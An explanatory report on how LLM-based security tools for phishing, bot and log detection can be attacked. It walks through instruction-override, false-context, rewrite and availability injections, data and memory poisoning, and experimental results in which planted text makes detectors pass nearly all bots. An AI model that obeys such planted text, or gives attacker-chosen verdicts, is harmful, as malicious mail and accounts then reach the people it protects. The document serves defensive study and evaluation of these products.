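# Attack surfaces of LLM-powered security products

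## What are LLM-powered security products, and which of their inputs does the attacker write?

An LLM-powered security product is a tool in which a large language model (LLM) makes or informs a security verdict. An LLM is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. In these products, the continuation is the verdict, such as that an email is phishing (a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password or money), that a social media account is a bot, or that a piece of source code has a flaw an intruder could use.

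The model has to read an email to judge it, and if the email is malicious, the attacker wrote it. The same is true of a scam website or a bot's posts. Attacker-written evidence is material like this, which the product must inspect but the attacker wrote. It makes up a large part of a product's attack surface, which is every input, component and output through which an attacker can influence the product.

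Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, found severe weaknesses in LLMs that detect bots on Twitter, and wrote that their insights generalize to phishing detection, email classification and fraud analysis. Whether the insights do generalize depends a good deal on which inputs reach the model, in what form, and who wrote them.

### How a text generator becomes a classifier

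A developer turns an LLM into a classifier by putting instructions before and after the item to be classified. Orenstein and Birman's prompt is typical. It first tells the model that it is an expert in Twitter bots and asks for a single word, Human or Bot. It then gives the account's details (username, follower count, creation date and so on) and all its tweets, and ends by repeating the question. Practitioners call this arrangement a sandwich, and it is meant to bring the model back to its task after a long stretch of someone else's text.

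Nobody has to train anything for this. The developer writes a few sentences, and can swap in a newer model when one comes out.

Many products also require the model to explain its verdict. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested phishing-website detectors that receive a page's address, its HTML source and a screenshot. The model replies in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read, with a true-or-false field for phishing and a field for its rationale. Analysts like having the rationale, but it can't serve as an independent check on the verdict because it comes from a model that has just read the attacker's text.

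### Some current products

Sublime Security, an email security company, sells an agent named ASA (Autonomous Security Analyst). According to Sublime Security's *ASA*, the agent typically investigates a suspicious message in about a minute and can quarantine it without waiting for a person if the customer allows this.

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, since renamed the Security Alert Triage Agent, uses an LLM to sort the emails employees report into real threats and false alarms. Microsoft is extending it to some cloud and identity alerts. According to Microsoft, the agent leaves an incident open for an analyst when it finds a threat, but resolves the alert itself when it decides the alert is a false alarm, so it also closes alerts about real threats that it mistakes for false alarms.

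Google gives its model less to decide. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes what happens when a page shows certain warning signs, such as trying to lock the keyboard. Chrome passes the page's contents to Gemini Nano, a small LLM on the user's device, which extracts signals such as the page's apparent purpose. Safe Browsing, Google's existing service for spotting dangerous sites, combines those signals with other information and gives the final verdict. Bawa, Lim and Lu already listed prompt injection, which the next pages explain, among the exploits they were working on with researchers.

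LLM-powered security products also include code scanners. Anthropic's *Claude Security* looks for vulnerabilities in a customer's code, re-examines each finding to prove or disprove it, and proposes a fix that a person must approve.

### One suspicious email, step by step

Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email from "Payroll Team". It asks her to confirm her bank details and links to a sign-in page on a domain that looks almost like her employer's. She presses the report button. The stages described next are based mostly on Sublime's published descriptions of ASA, though other products have much the same ones.

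| Step | What the attacker writes | What the defender controls | What a third party vouches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The whole message | Which messages go to the model | That the sending domain's owner authorised the message |
| Parsing | Subject, display name, body, hidden text, links, attachments | Which parts survive, and under what label | Nothing new |
| Prompt | Everything in the data slot | The instructions around that slot | Nothing new |
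| Model and tools | The linked page, the contents of attached files | The choice of model and tools, the sender's history with the company | The domain's registration record |
| Output parser | Nothing directly | Permitted verdicts, thresholds, handling of broken replies | Nothing |
| Action | Nothing directly | What each verdict sets off | Nothing |

Sublime Security sends its ASA agent only the emails that users report and those that an earlier scoring stage marks as suspicious or can't classify. An email that the scorer clears and nobody reports never reaches the agent.

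By this point the mail system has usually checked the sender's domain. The DMARC standard ties such checks to the domain in the "From" line. Its current version, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), states that a pass proves only that the domain's owner authorised this use of the domain. The standard doesn't cover lookalike domains or misleading display names. In the payroll example the attacker owns the lookalike domain, so a pass would prove only that the attacker authorised its use.

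**Parsing.** Software then splits the message into its parts. In an example from Sublime Security's *Introduction to the Message Data Model*, the parser separates the sender's display name from the actual address, a Gmail account. Separating them is useful because anybody can type any display name.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) reports that phishing emails routinely contain text hidden from the recipient to evade detection. The study discards this text because it examines what victims read, but the choice is harder for a security product. If the product's parser drops the hidden text, the model loses a strong sign that something is wrong. If the parser keeps it, the attacker can send the model text that the recipient won't see. Parsers also normalise the text they keep, as in the test pipeline of *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*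 (2025), so the model judges a processed version of the email rather than the original.

The product now builds its prompt by placing the parsed fields inside instructions written by the defender. The attacker wrote nearly everything in those fields. *AI safety evolved*, by Filar and Luthra, explains that Sublime marks the subject, body, links and attachments as untrusted and tells the model to treat them as evidence, never as commands.

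**Model and tools.** ASA can then use tools to gather more information. Sublime Security's *How ASA thinks* lists tools that open attachments, follow links, take screenshots, look up the sender's past messages to the company, and fetch a domain's public registration record (WHOIS).

These results all arrive as tool output, but they deserve very different amounts of trust. The sender's history comes from the defender's own records. The registration date comes from the domain registry, and an attacker can't backdate it, though the attacker does choose the domain name and may have supplied a false name and address. The attacker also wrote the entire page behind the link, so an agent that opens the page to gather evidence takes in a second hostile document.

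The **output parser** is ordinary software that turns the model's text into one of a few permitted values. ASA has five: malicious, spam, graymail (roughly, unwanted bulk mail), benign and unknown. According to Filar and Luthra, a verdict with too little confidence automatically becomes unknown. The product also has to handle a reply that is a refusal, stops halfway or isn't in the right format.

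**Action.** In passive mode ASA only writes a report. In active mode it can move a malicious message out of the inbox, and it can mark a benign one as reviewed, which takes it off the analysts' list. A message it labels "unknown" always goes to a person. Filar stresses in *How Sublime’s AI agents are secure by design* that the platform enforces the agent's limits, so an email that fools the model still can't make it delete mail or change settings. This protects against the more extreme outcomes, but the attacker in this example only wants ASA to label the message "benign".

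### Why the email can talk to the model

Telephone networks once had a version of this problem. They carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, and people learned to operate the switches by whistling. The phone companies fixed it in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024).

Databases had a similar flaw and a similar fix. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Where developers use them, parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

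No such repair exists for LLMs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model processes instructions and data alike as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it predicts the next one. Developers can mark some of the text as untrusted and train a model to give the marked text less authority. Both measures help, but the marks are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and the model's tendency to follow them is learned and can fail. David C thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully stop prompt injection the way parameterised queries stopped SQL injection.

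Prompt injection is text placed in the inspected material so that the model treats it as guidance for its own task. An older statistical filter can't take guidance from an email's text, because it turns the email into numbers, such as word frequencies and link counts, and adds them up with weights learned from past mail. Attackers can fool such a filter by padding the message with innocent words until the total drops below the threshold. They still use this technique. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don’t look like what you’re seeing in social media* shows a phishing email with the text of an unrelated, legitimate newsletter pasted in to make the whole message look benign.

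Padding may work on an LLM as well, but the meaning of a sentence can also affect an LLM's verdict. A note claiming that a page is part of a staff training exercise would hardly change the score from a word-counting filter, which doesn't process meaning. An LLM does, and may treat the claim as true. The attacker can therefore write to the model in ordinary language and no longer has to guess how a filter weights each word.

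LLMs also differ from statistical filters in their output. A statistical filter returns a number for every email unless it crashes, while an LLM returns text, which can be a refusal, rambling, or valid JSON with the wrong field names.

Product makers have good reasons to let LLMs read input that attackers write. Koide and colleagues note that older website detectors often depend on a fixed list of known brands and logos and struggle with attacks they haven't seen before, while LLMs can work out the purpose of an unfamiliar page in many languages. But attackers can also write content that targets this ability.

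### Notation

Orenstein and Birman describe all this with a small formula. Slightly simplified:

*P* = prefix + data + suffix

Here *P* is the full prompt and "+" joins text end to end. The data is the item itself, and the prefix and suffix are the defender's instructions before and after it. A detector *D* reads the prompt and returns 1 for malicious or 0 for legitimate.

The attacker can change only the data. One way is to replace it with a reworded version. The other is to leave it alone and add something. Either way the result is a new prompt *P′*, and the attack on a malicious item succeeds when

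*D*(*P*) = 1 and *D*(*P′*) = 0.

An attack succeeds if the product flagged the item before the change and passed it afterwards. Items that the product would have missed anyway do not count.

In the paper's formula, the injected text is part of the data, next to the tweets, and the defender's prefix and suffix don't change. The paper's description of injection attacks as modifying the prompt and not the content is therefore imprecise. The attacker only needs to be able to post, send or publish something the product will read, and never needs access to the product itself. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, calls this indirect delivery, as opposed to typing into the system directly.

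### Four classes of attack

A harmless recruitment example from David C shows how the attacks differ. An employer asks an LLM whether each CV meets a job's requirements, which are a forklift licence and two years of warehouse experience. One applicant has neither.

- **Instruction override:** the applicant adds a line in white text on a white background, telling the model to approve the CV. This is a prompt injection that openly orders the model to drop its task or return a given verdict.
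- **False-context attack:** the applicant adds a note that the company's other branch has already checked the licence and kept the paperwork. The note orders nothing. It supplies a false innocent explanation for something that looks bad.
- **Rewrite attack:** the applicant adds nothing, and turns "helped out in my uncle's shop at Christmas" into "seasonal stock handling and inventory control". In a security setting, the attacker rewords malicious content so that it still does its job but looks legitimate.
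- **Availability attack:** the CV asks the model to write out every whole number before it answers, so the reply hits its length limit and no verdict arrives. Text that provokes a refusal, or a reply in an unusable format, has the same effect.

Research papers use other names for these attacks. Koide and colleagues use the term "legitimate pretexting" for a false-context attack, which they count as prompt injection. Their "role hijacking", in which the attacker tells the model to judge as a less careful person would, is closest to an instruction override. Three of their techniques are availability attacks: triggering a safety refusal, corrupting the output format, and flooding the model with work.

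These categories overlap, since an availability attack may well contain an order. McHugh sensibly labels such attacks by the effect the attacker wants, because an attacker can word the same intention in many ways. By that rule, the CV's request for numbers is an availability attack, even if it is worded as an order. Hiding text is separate from the type of attack, since white text can conceal either an override or a false explanation from a human reader.

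All four attacks happen at the time of use, when a finished model reads a hostile item. Orenstein and Birman distinguish them from attacks on training, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in a model's training data. Poisoning requires a way to add to that data and can affect every later verdict, whereas an attack at the time of use requires only one email and normally affects only the verdict on that email.

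Products with a memory fall somewhere in between. Microsoft lets analysts correct its agent's verdict on a reported email and store the correction as a lesson for similar emails later. The analyst must choose to store the lesson and sees a preview first, but an email that misleads the analyst too could still leave a bad lesson in the agent's memory.

### How to count successes and mistakes

Studies of these attacks report several different rates that are easy to confuse. The example below uses invented counts. A product examines 100 phishing emails and 900 legitimate ones. The attacker then alters the 100 phishing emails and sends them again.

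| Emails | Flagged | Passed as legitimate | No usable verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, before the attack | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| The same phishing, after the attack | 36 | 58 | 6 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 45 | 855 | 0 | 900 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of malicious items that the product flags. Here it falls from 90% to 36%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that the product flags. It stays at 5% (45 of 900) because the legitimate mail is unchanged.

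Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. Before the attack, the product flags 135 emails and 90 of them are phishing, a precision of 67%. After the attack, 36 of the 81 flagged emails are phishing, or 44%. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. In a real mailbox, where phishing is much rarer than one email in ten, precision can be far lower at the same recall. Filar and Luthra describe a precision check at Sublime. In their illustrative example, the company holds back a release if human reviewers confirm 97% of the agent's high-confidence "malicious" verdicts one month and only 91% after a change of model.

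The same experiment can honestly yield an attack success rate of 64%, 60% or 53%, depending on which emails and verdicts are counted. If the rate is the share of attacked emails that escape a correct verdict, it is 64 of 100. But ten of the 100 emails had already got through before the attack. If the 36 emails still flagged were all flagged the first time, then 54 of the 90 that the product originally caught now escape, or 60%. If only a clear "legitimate" counts as success, as in Orenstein and Birman's formula, the six emails without a verdict no longer count as successes, and the rate is 48 of 90, or 53%.

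Koide and colleagues count every outcome other than "phishing" as a success for the attacker, including refusals and broken replies, reasoning that these still break an automated pipeline. They first checked that the models flagged the unaltered test pages, so few, if any, of these successes are pages the models would have missed anyway. Whether a missing verdict helps an attacker depends on the product. If the product passes the email to a human, as ASA does when its verdict is "unknown", an analyst has to spend some time on it. If the product lets the email through by default, a missing verdict has the same effect as "legitimate".

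Accuracy, the share of all items that the product gets right, is the figure that needs the most care. In the table it falls only from 94.5% to 89.1%, although the product now misses most of the phishing, because it still gets most of the 900 legitimate emails right. With equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails and the same error rates, accuracy would fall by 27 points. Orenstein and Birman measure their attacks mainly by lost accuracy, on a balanced set of 1,000 bots and 1,000 genuine accounts. Even there, accuracy can make a detector look better than it is. Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, scored 52% before any attack while catching fewer than one bot in twenty.

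## What weaknesses were found in LLM-based bot detection?

Bot operators have adapted to each new kind of detector. They changed the bots' profiles when detectors looked at profile data, then reposted genuine content to dilute the malicious posts when detectors began to analyse text. *What Does the Bot Say?* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes this arms race and asks what LLMs would add to each side.

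The researchers built detectors from three 2023 models: Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Separate copies of a model judged an account's profile, its posts and the surrounding accounts, and a majority vote decided whether the account was a bot. With prompting alone, Mistral-7B's combined vote had an accuracy of only 0.609 on TwiBot-20, one of the two datasets. After training on 1,000 labelled accounts, the ChatGPT version beat the best earlier detectors on both datasets. The largest improvement was 9.1%, on TwiBot-22, where the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 0.726 to 0.792.

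The researchers then had LLMs disguise the bots. The abstract reports that this cut the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%. The largest drop came from letting LLaMA2-70B choose which accounts each bot should follow and unfollow, which lowered the F1 score of BotRGCN, an older detector that analyses the follow network, from 0.766 to 0.539. Having LLMs rewrite the bots' posts had a smaller effect, at worst lowering the accuracy of BotPercent, another older detector, from 0.755 to 0.649. That fall is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives BotPercent's accuracy before any disguise as 0.845.

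The trained LLM detectors were much more robust. Their combined vote lost 2.3% of its accuracy on average, and the accuracy of the ChatGPT detector that used only profile and text fell from 0.862 to 0.835 under the most damaging rewrite. The attacks affected their confidence scores more. When the attacker changed both the text and the follow list, the gap between the detectors' confidence and their accuracy grew by 28.4% on average, which matters for any product that acts only above a confidence threshold.

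So in early 2024 LLMs looked like the sturdier kind of detector. But Feng and colleagues tested no prompt injection.

### The 2026 experiment

Orenstein and Birman tested both rewriting and injection. They drew 1,000 bots and 1,000 genuine accounts at random from TwiBot-20, a dataset of 229,573 users, about 33 million tweets and 455,958 follow relationships (Feng, 2021). The detectors were Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, both from 2024, and the older Mistral-7B. All three are small open models that had not been trained for the task, and the whole experiment ran on one Apple computer. Each model received an account's profile and tweets inside the sandwich prompt described earlier.

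The models did not see the follow relationships. Orenstein and Birman argue that a bot operator can easily rewrite text, but that profile data is hard to fake and connections take effort to build. That is fair for followers, since a bot can't make real people follow it. But a bot can choose whom it follows, and this did the most damage in 2024.

Orenstein and Birman rewrote the bots' tweets in four ways. In zero-shot rewriting, an LLM makes a tweet sound more legitimate. Few-shot rewriting also gives it example tweets to work from. In classifier guidance, a separate bot detector helps steer the rewriting. Feature guidance, which they introduce as new, tells the LLM to watch for the sentiment and topics that reveal a bot. They used all three models both to rewrite tweets and to judge the results.

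They also tried three injections, each a short text planted among a bot's tweets. The "reasoning" injection is an instruction override that tells the model not to call the account a bot. The "safety" injection is meant to provoke a refusal, and the "out-of-service" injection instructs the model to repeat one word without end. Both are availability attacks, but the out-of-service injection is also partly an override because the word to repeat describes the account favourably. None of the three is a false-context attack. In the paper's sample prompt, the injected text appears between the last tweet and the closing question.

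Each cell below gives accuracy, then recall. The rewriting rows are averages over the three models that wrote the disguises, recalculated from the appendix. Three of the accuracy averages differ from the main text's by up to about one percentage point.

| Condition | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.908 / 0.993 | 0.8925 / 0.865 | 0.5195 / 0.045 |
| Zero-shot rewrite | 0.810 / 0.770 | 0.638 / 0.340 | 0.527 / 0.055 |
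| Few-shot rewrite | 0.893 / 0.914 | 0.636 / 0.359 | 0.547 / 0.108 |
| Classifier guidance | 0.857 / 0.879 | 0.573 / 0.221 | 0.565 / 0.139 |
| Feature guidance | 0.821 / 0.782 | 0.574 / 0.222 | 0.509 / 0.018 |
| Reasoning injection | 0.473 / 0.123 | 0.4605 / 0.001 | 0.5045 / 0.015 |
| Safety injection | 0.5685 / 0.314 | 0.4705 / 0.021 | 0.6195 / 0.245 |
| Out-of-service injection | 0.421 / 0.019 | 0.468 / 0.016 | 0.5255 / 0.057 |

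### What rewriting did

Of the 1,000 bots in the set, Gemma caught 865 before any attack, but only 65 after Mistral rewrote the tweets with feature guidance. Llama also did much worse on the same rewrites, dropping from 993 to 648, but it still caught most of the bots.

Mistral was nearly useless at detecting bots, but its rewrites disguised them best. Averaged over the four techniques, they reduced Llama's accuracy to 0.812 and Gemma's to 0.561. Gemma's rewrites were the least effective, leaving Llama's accuracy at 0.894. An operator can therefore disguise a bot using a model that is poor at detecting them.

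LLMs are not always better at detecting bots whose text they rewrote themselves. In 2024, Feng and colleagues saw a hint that a model can recognise its own writing, as their ChatGPT detectors performed better against ChatGPT's edits than against LLaMA2's. Orenstein and Birman found the reverse for Llama, which caught 677 bots when it wrote the zero-shot rewrites itself, 783 when Mistral wrote them and 851 when Gemma did.

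Small differences in these results deserve little weight. Rewriting a bot's tweets shouldn't affect the verdicts on genuine accounts, but those verdicts changed too. Llama wrongly flagged 177 genuine accounts in the clean run and between 118 and 176 in the rewriting runs, so something besides the bots' tweets must have changed. When Gemma wrote few-shot disguises, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.908 to 0.925 even though it caught 25 fewer bots, because it flagged fewer genuine accounts.

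It is also unclear how much text the attack replaced. According to the appendix, the 2,000 accounts had more than three million tweets, of which almost 200,000 were selected for rewriting. If both counts are right, most of the bots' tweets probably reached the detectors unaltered, and rewriting all of them might harm detection more. But the larger count may be a mistake, since TwiBot-20 as a whole averages fewer than 150 tweets per user.

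Disguising a tweet is useful only if the tweet still serves its purpose, and Orenstein and Birman do not report checking this. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each rewritten post's similarity to the original on a four-point scale, and concluded that the rewrites generally preserved the content. But in one of their printed examples, a one-line slogan about money became the biography of a newspaper reporter.

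Gemma's sharp drop is hard to reconcile with the 2024 results, in which a trained ChatGPT detector that also relied on profile and text lost less than three points. That detector had learned from 1,000 labelled accounts, while Gemma had only a prompt. The underlying models and the rewrites also differed, and neither experiment shows which of these differences explains the gap. A product maker can't assume from the 2026 figures that every LLM detector is this easy to fool with rewording, or from the 2024 figures that training will protect a detector.

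### What injection did

Injection was far more damaging. The abstract reports that it reduced accuracy by up to 48%, and some arithmetic shows that this left the detectors doing much less than half their work.

With equal numbers of bots and genuine accounts, accuracy is the average of two shares, the bots caught and the genuine accounts passed:

accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

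Without an attack, Gemma's false positive rate was 0.08, so it passed 920 of the 1,000 genuine accounts. Under the reasoning injection, it classified 921 of all 2,000 accounts correctly, an accuracy of 0.4605. If the injection did not affect its results on genuine accounts, Gemma caught only one of the 1,000 bots.

The paper's appendix shows that under the reasoning injection, Gemma's recall was 0.001 and its false positive rate was still 0.08. False positive rates matched the clean run for all three models under all three injections, so the whole loss of accuracy comes from missed bots. The paper calculates attack success using only the bots that the detector caught in the clean run. Gemma had caught 865, and at least 864 of them evaded detection under the reasoning injection, an attack success rate of 99.9%.

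The 48% drop is relative. Gemma's accuracy averaged 0.466 over the three injections, which is 48%, or 43 percentage points, below 0.8925. It couldn't have gone much lower, because a detector that answers "human" every time still gets half of a balanced set right. An accuracy near 0.5 can therefore mean the detector has stopped detecting bots altogether.

Llama had resisted rewriting fairly well, but this evidently did not predict how well it would resist injected instructions. It did little better than Gemma, catching 123 bots under the reasoning injection, 314 under the safety injection and just 19 under the out-of-service injection.

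In Orenstein and Birman's results, the out-of-service injection lowered accuracy slightly more than the reasoning injection, which they call the most effective overall. Averaged over Llama and Gemma, the two models that worked as detectors before any injection, accuracy fell to 0.445 with the out-of-service injection and 0.467 with the reasoning injection.

The significance of that ranking depends on how Orenstein and Birman counted refusals and replies that ran on without reaching a verdict, which they don't explain. Their formula allows only two outcomes, bot or human, so they may well have counted a missing verdict as "human". If so, a platform that sends cases without a verdict to a person for review would miss fewer bots under the two availability attacks than the table suggests. This review wouldn't help against a successful override, because the model returns the single word "Human"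 in the format the product expects.

### Why Mistral looked robust

Mistral withstood the injections best, as measured by lost accuracy. Its average accuracy rose by about 6%, and Orenstein and Birman describe it as "paradoxically most robust".

Mistral's verdict counts explain the apparent paradox. In the clean run, it flagged 45 bots and six genuine accounts, and called the other 1,949 accounts (97% of the set) human. An attack that tries to make the model answer "human" could therefore change almost none of its answers. If all 45 bots had escaped detection, Mistral's accuracy would have fallen only from 0.5195 to 0.497.

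Mistral caught few bots to begin with, and the reasoning injection cut that number by two-thirds, from 45 to 15. Its accuracy barely changed.

The safety injection had the opposite effect, raising the number of bots Mistral caught to 245. Orenstein and Birman noticed that Mistral, unlike the other models, tended to answer both the original question and the injected one, which they took as a sign of robustness. This tendency may be related to the rise. But a detector that misses three out of four bots is of little use, and they conclude that Mistral performs too poorly to count as robust.

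Rewriting gives the same false impression. Mistral's average accuracy rose under three of the four techniques, but its average recall never exceeded 0.14.

### Doubts about the clean scores

An accuracy of 0.908 is remarkably high for a small model with no training in the task. Feng and colleagues reached 0.899 on TwiBot-20, one of the best results in their comparison, by training ChatGPT and combining five detectors.

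Other researchers have got much lower scores from similar models. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) prompted four models on the same dataset, using the code from the 2024 work. Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to Orenstein and Birman's best detector, scored 0.51. Mistral-7B scored 0.55, and the best of the four, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, scored 0.669. The prompts, account samples and exact Llama versions differ, so the results don't contradict each other outright, but a 40-point gap between such similar Llama models needs an explanation.

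Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that whether Twitter has verified an account is enough to separate bots from humans in TwiBot-20 with an accuracy of 0.82. They trace this to how the dataset was built. Its makers started from well-known, verified users, worked outwards through their connections, and automatically labelled every verified account as human. Because Orenstein and Birman's prompt includes the verification field, their models could have scored quite well while making little use of the tweets.

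The models may also have relied on memory. In a poster on the same work, Orenstein and Birman acknowledge that all three models may have seen TwiBot-20, since it came out in 2021, before they were trained. They answer that they are interested in the relative effect of the attacks, which they consider valid whatever the models' starting performance.

That answer is convincing for the injections. Llama flagged 993 bots before the attack and 19 after it, with the original tweets still in the prompt, so the planted text overrode whatever had led it to the right verdict. The argument is weaker for rewriting. If a model recognised some bots from its training data, any change to the wording could break the match, and a bot might escape detection even if its new tweets weren't persuasive.

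### What the experiment leaves out

All three models were old and small by the standards of August 2026, and Orenstein and Birman leave larger ones to future work. The recall figures therefore can't be used to estimate how well a current commercial product would perform, but they do show that a sandwich prompt alone failed to keep two otherwise competent detectors on task.

According to *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), TwiBot-20 and most similar datasets also consist mainly of traditional bots, so they don't suit research on bots that LLMs operate. Hays and colleagues found more generally that detectors that do well on one Twitter dataset often fail on others. When they trained a conventional classifier on nine other datasets and tested it on TwiBot-20, its accuracy was 0.52.

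Leaving out the follow network could bias the results in either direction. A product that uses the network has evidence that tweets cannot alter, which may make both kinds of attack less effective. But the network also gives attackers another channel to exploit, as BotRGCN's failure showed in 2024.

The attacks also used only tweets. Orenstein and Birman didn't try to attack through profile data, which they treat as relatively static. An account's profile description and location are also free text in the same prompt, and the operator can change them at will, so the attack surface of a real product should include these fields as well as posts.

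Finally, no attacker in the experiment studied a failed attempt and tried something else. Orenstein and Birman mention "adaptive" attacks in their abstract, but they fixed the techniques in advance and processed each account once. Classifier guidance comes closest to adaptation, because the writer gets help from a bot detector.

La Gatta and colleagues worked with data on bots that do learn in this way. A program controlled 80 bot accounts on a purpose-built social platform for five days, in four influence campaigns. It had been trained with rewards for winning followers and shifting their opinions, and penalties whenever a detector got one of its bots suspended. From this it learned when to post, whom to follow and when to lie low. That detector was a conventional classifier. La Gatta and colleagues also ran LLM detectors on the recorded data, but none of the bots had trained against an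 LLM. The experiment still gives some idea of an opponent that could keep trying until something worked, which Orenstein and Birman's study lacks. Orenstein and Birman developed several defences and an ensemble of models named LSABRE, but they also tested these against fixed attacks.

### The claim that the insights generalize

The abstract of the August 2026 paper states that "our methodology and insights generalize to a broad class of LLM-powered cybersecurity systems" and gives phishing detection, email classification and fraud analysis as examples. The introduction similarly calls the approaches and insights "broadly applicable across various cyber threat domains in production systems".

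No experiment in the paper supports either sentence. The experiments cover only Twitter accounts and only verdicts on whether an account is a bot. Orenstein and Birman use an analogy with Anthropic's code scanner as a reason to study such products, but they did not attack the scanner or any phishing, email or fraud detector.

The poster's conclusion makes a more careful claim, which covers only the methodology. That is much easier to accept, since anyone can rewrite a phishing email or insert an instruction into it and then count how many get through. The paper's claim about insights is stronger because it implies that the findings would also hold in the new setting, for example that injection does more harm than rewriting, or that a model that resists rewording may still follow an inserted instruction.

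Orenstein and Birman propose, as future work, trying the same attacks on Facebook, YouTube and Reddit to find out whether the results transfer. Since the Twitter results may not apply even to Facebook, they may also not apply to email filters, which have much less in common with Twitter.

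## What decides whether a weakness carries over to another security task?

Orenstein and Birman claim that the weaknesses they found on Twitter should turn up in other security products, and there is a simple argument for this. A phishing detector can run on the same model as a bot detector, and both put the defender's instructions and the attacker's text into one prompt, with no firm boundary between them. If a sentence planted among tweets can change the bot detector's verdict, a sentence planted in an email should be able to change the phishing detector's, since nothing in the mechanism depends on tweets.

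McHugh breaks an injection into seven components, which supports this view. One is the carrier, the innocent-looking document around the injection, such as a bug report, CV, calendar invitation or program file. Another is the payload, which is what the attacker wants done. An attacker who wants a "benign" verdict could keep the payload and change the carrier.

But this shows only that the attack could work elsewhere, not how often. "The same kind of model" also covers a lot of variation. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often an injection that hijacked one model also hijacked another. Injections that worked on GPT-5 carried over 82.5% of the time on average, but those that worked on the less robust DeepSeek-R1 did so only 39.1% of the time. Orenstein and Birman's injections worked on small models from 2024, so they may also carry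 over less often.

### The older evidence on changing the task

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, tested prompt injection on seven language tasks: detecting duplicate sentences, correcting grammar, detecting hate speech, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, detecting spam text messages, and summarising. Each task served as both the application's intended task and the attacker's substitute. They ran the resulting 49 combinations on ten models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2.

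The strongest attack tested combined a fake answer to the original task with an order to ignore earlier instructions. Its attack success value, which measures how well the model did the attacker's task judged against the correct answer, averaged 0.62 across all models and task combinations. Its matching rate averaged 0.78. This measure compares the model's reply with the one it gives when asked directly to do the attacker's task, so being bad at that task doesn't lower the score.

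The application's intended task made very little difference. Averaged over the ten models, the attack success value stayed between 0.59 and 0.64 for every intended task. The task the attacker wanted done mattered more, with values from 0.34 for summarising to 0.89 for sentiment analysis.

The combination closest to a security product used spam detection as both the original task and the attacker's injected task. The attacker added an instruction and a harmless message to a spam message, and GPT-4 gave the attacker's preferred answer, "non-spam", in 95% of the sampled cases. Liu and colleagues did not exclude spam that GPT-4 would have missed anyway, but its accuracy without an attack was 92%, so such misses can't explain much of the result.

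These figures are out of date. In 2023, larger models tended to be easier to divert, and Liu and colleagues suspected this was because they followed instructions better. Newer models are harder to divert, at least with explicit instructions. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted such instructions in synthetic log entries, and GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, labeled none of the malicious entries benign as a result.

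In 2023, attack success also differed more between tasks once the application had some protection. Without any, GPT-4's attack success values ranged from 0.73 to 0.76 across the seven real jobs. With the sandwich prompt that Orenstein and Birman later adopted, they ranged from 0.26 for grammar correction and sentiment to 0.70 for summarising, with spam detection at 0.57. Attack success may therefore be similar across tasks only when models are unprotected, and a product maker who measures a defence on one task can't assume it will work as well on another.

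*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. The researchers replayed the attacks on GPT-4o, and 58% succeeded. When they tried the same attacks on a data-analysis agent with different instructions and tools, 37% succeeded. When an LLM reworded the attacks for new goals, 28% led to an unauthorised file upload and 45% to a deleted calendar entry. The attacks carried over at lower success rates, but they made an assistant take an action rather than change a security verdict.

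*PIArena* (2026) sorts existing injection benchmarks into general language tasks and agent scenarios. Both kinds provide little information about cases where text edited by an attacker must still work to steal a password, or where the verdict also depends on a bank's records. Five such conditions could make the same weakness serious in one product and minor in another.

### How much of the evidence the attacker writes

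The owner of a scam website writes the whole page and can include as much false explanation as seems useful, but an intruder writes only parts of the server log entry that records the visit. The parts Pandey and Bhujang list include the requested web address, the name the visiting program gives for itself, the domain name it looks up and the username it tries. The server adds other facts, such as the time of the request.

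Even a small share can be enough. Orenstein and Birman's injections worked although they were short texts among all of an account's tweets. The share probably matters more for the other attacks, because rewording can't remove a suspicious fact that somebody else recorded, and a false explanation has to fit the surrounding facts.

Logs also suit the attacker because the server records every request by design, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to open anything. The same request can carry both the intrusion and the injection.

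### Whether the malicious item still works after the change

A phishing page has to look right to the victim and send the password to the attacker, but much of its code can change without affecting either. *PhishLang* (2024) describes 16 such changes to a page's HTML. Malware is harder to alter, because a careless change can stop the program from running.

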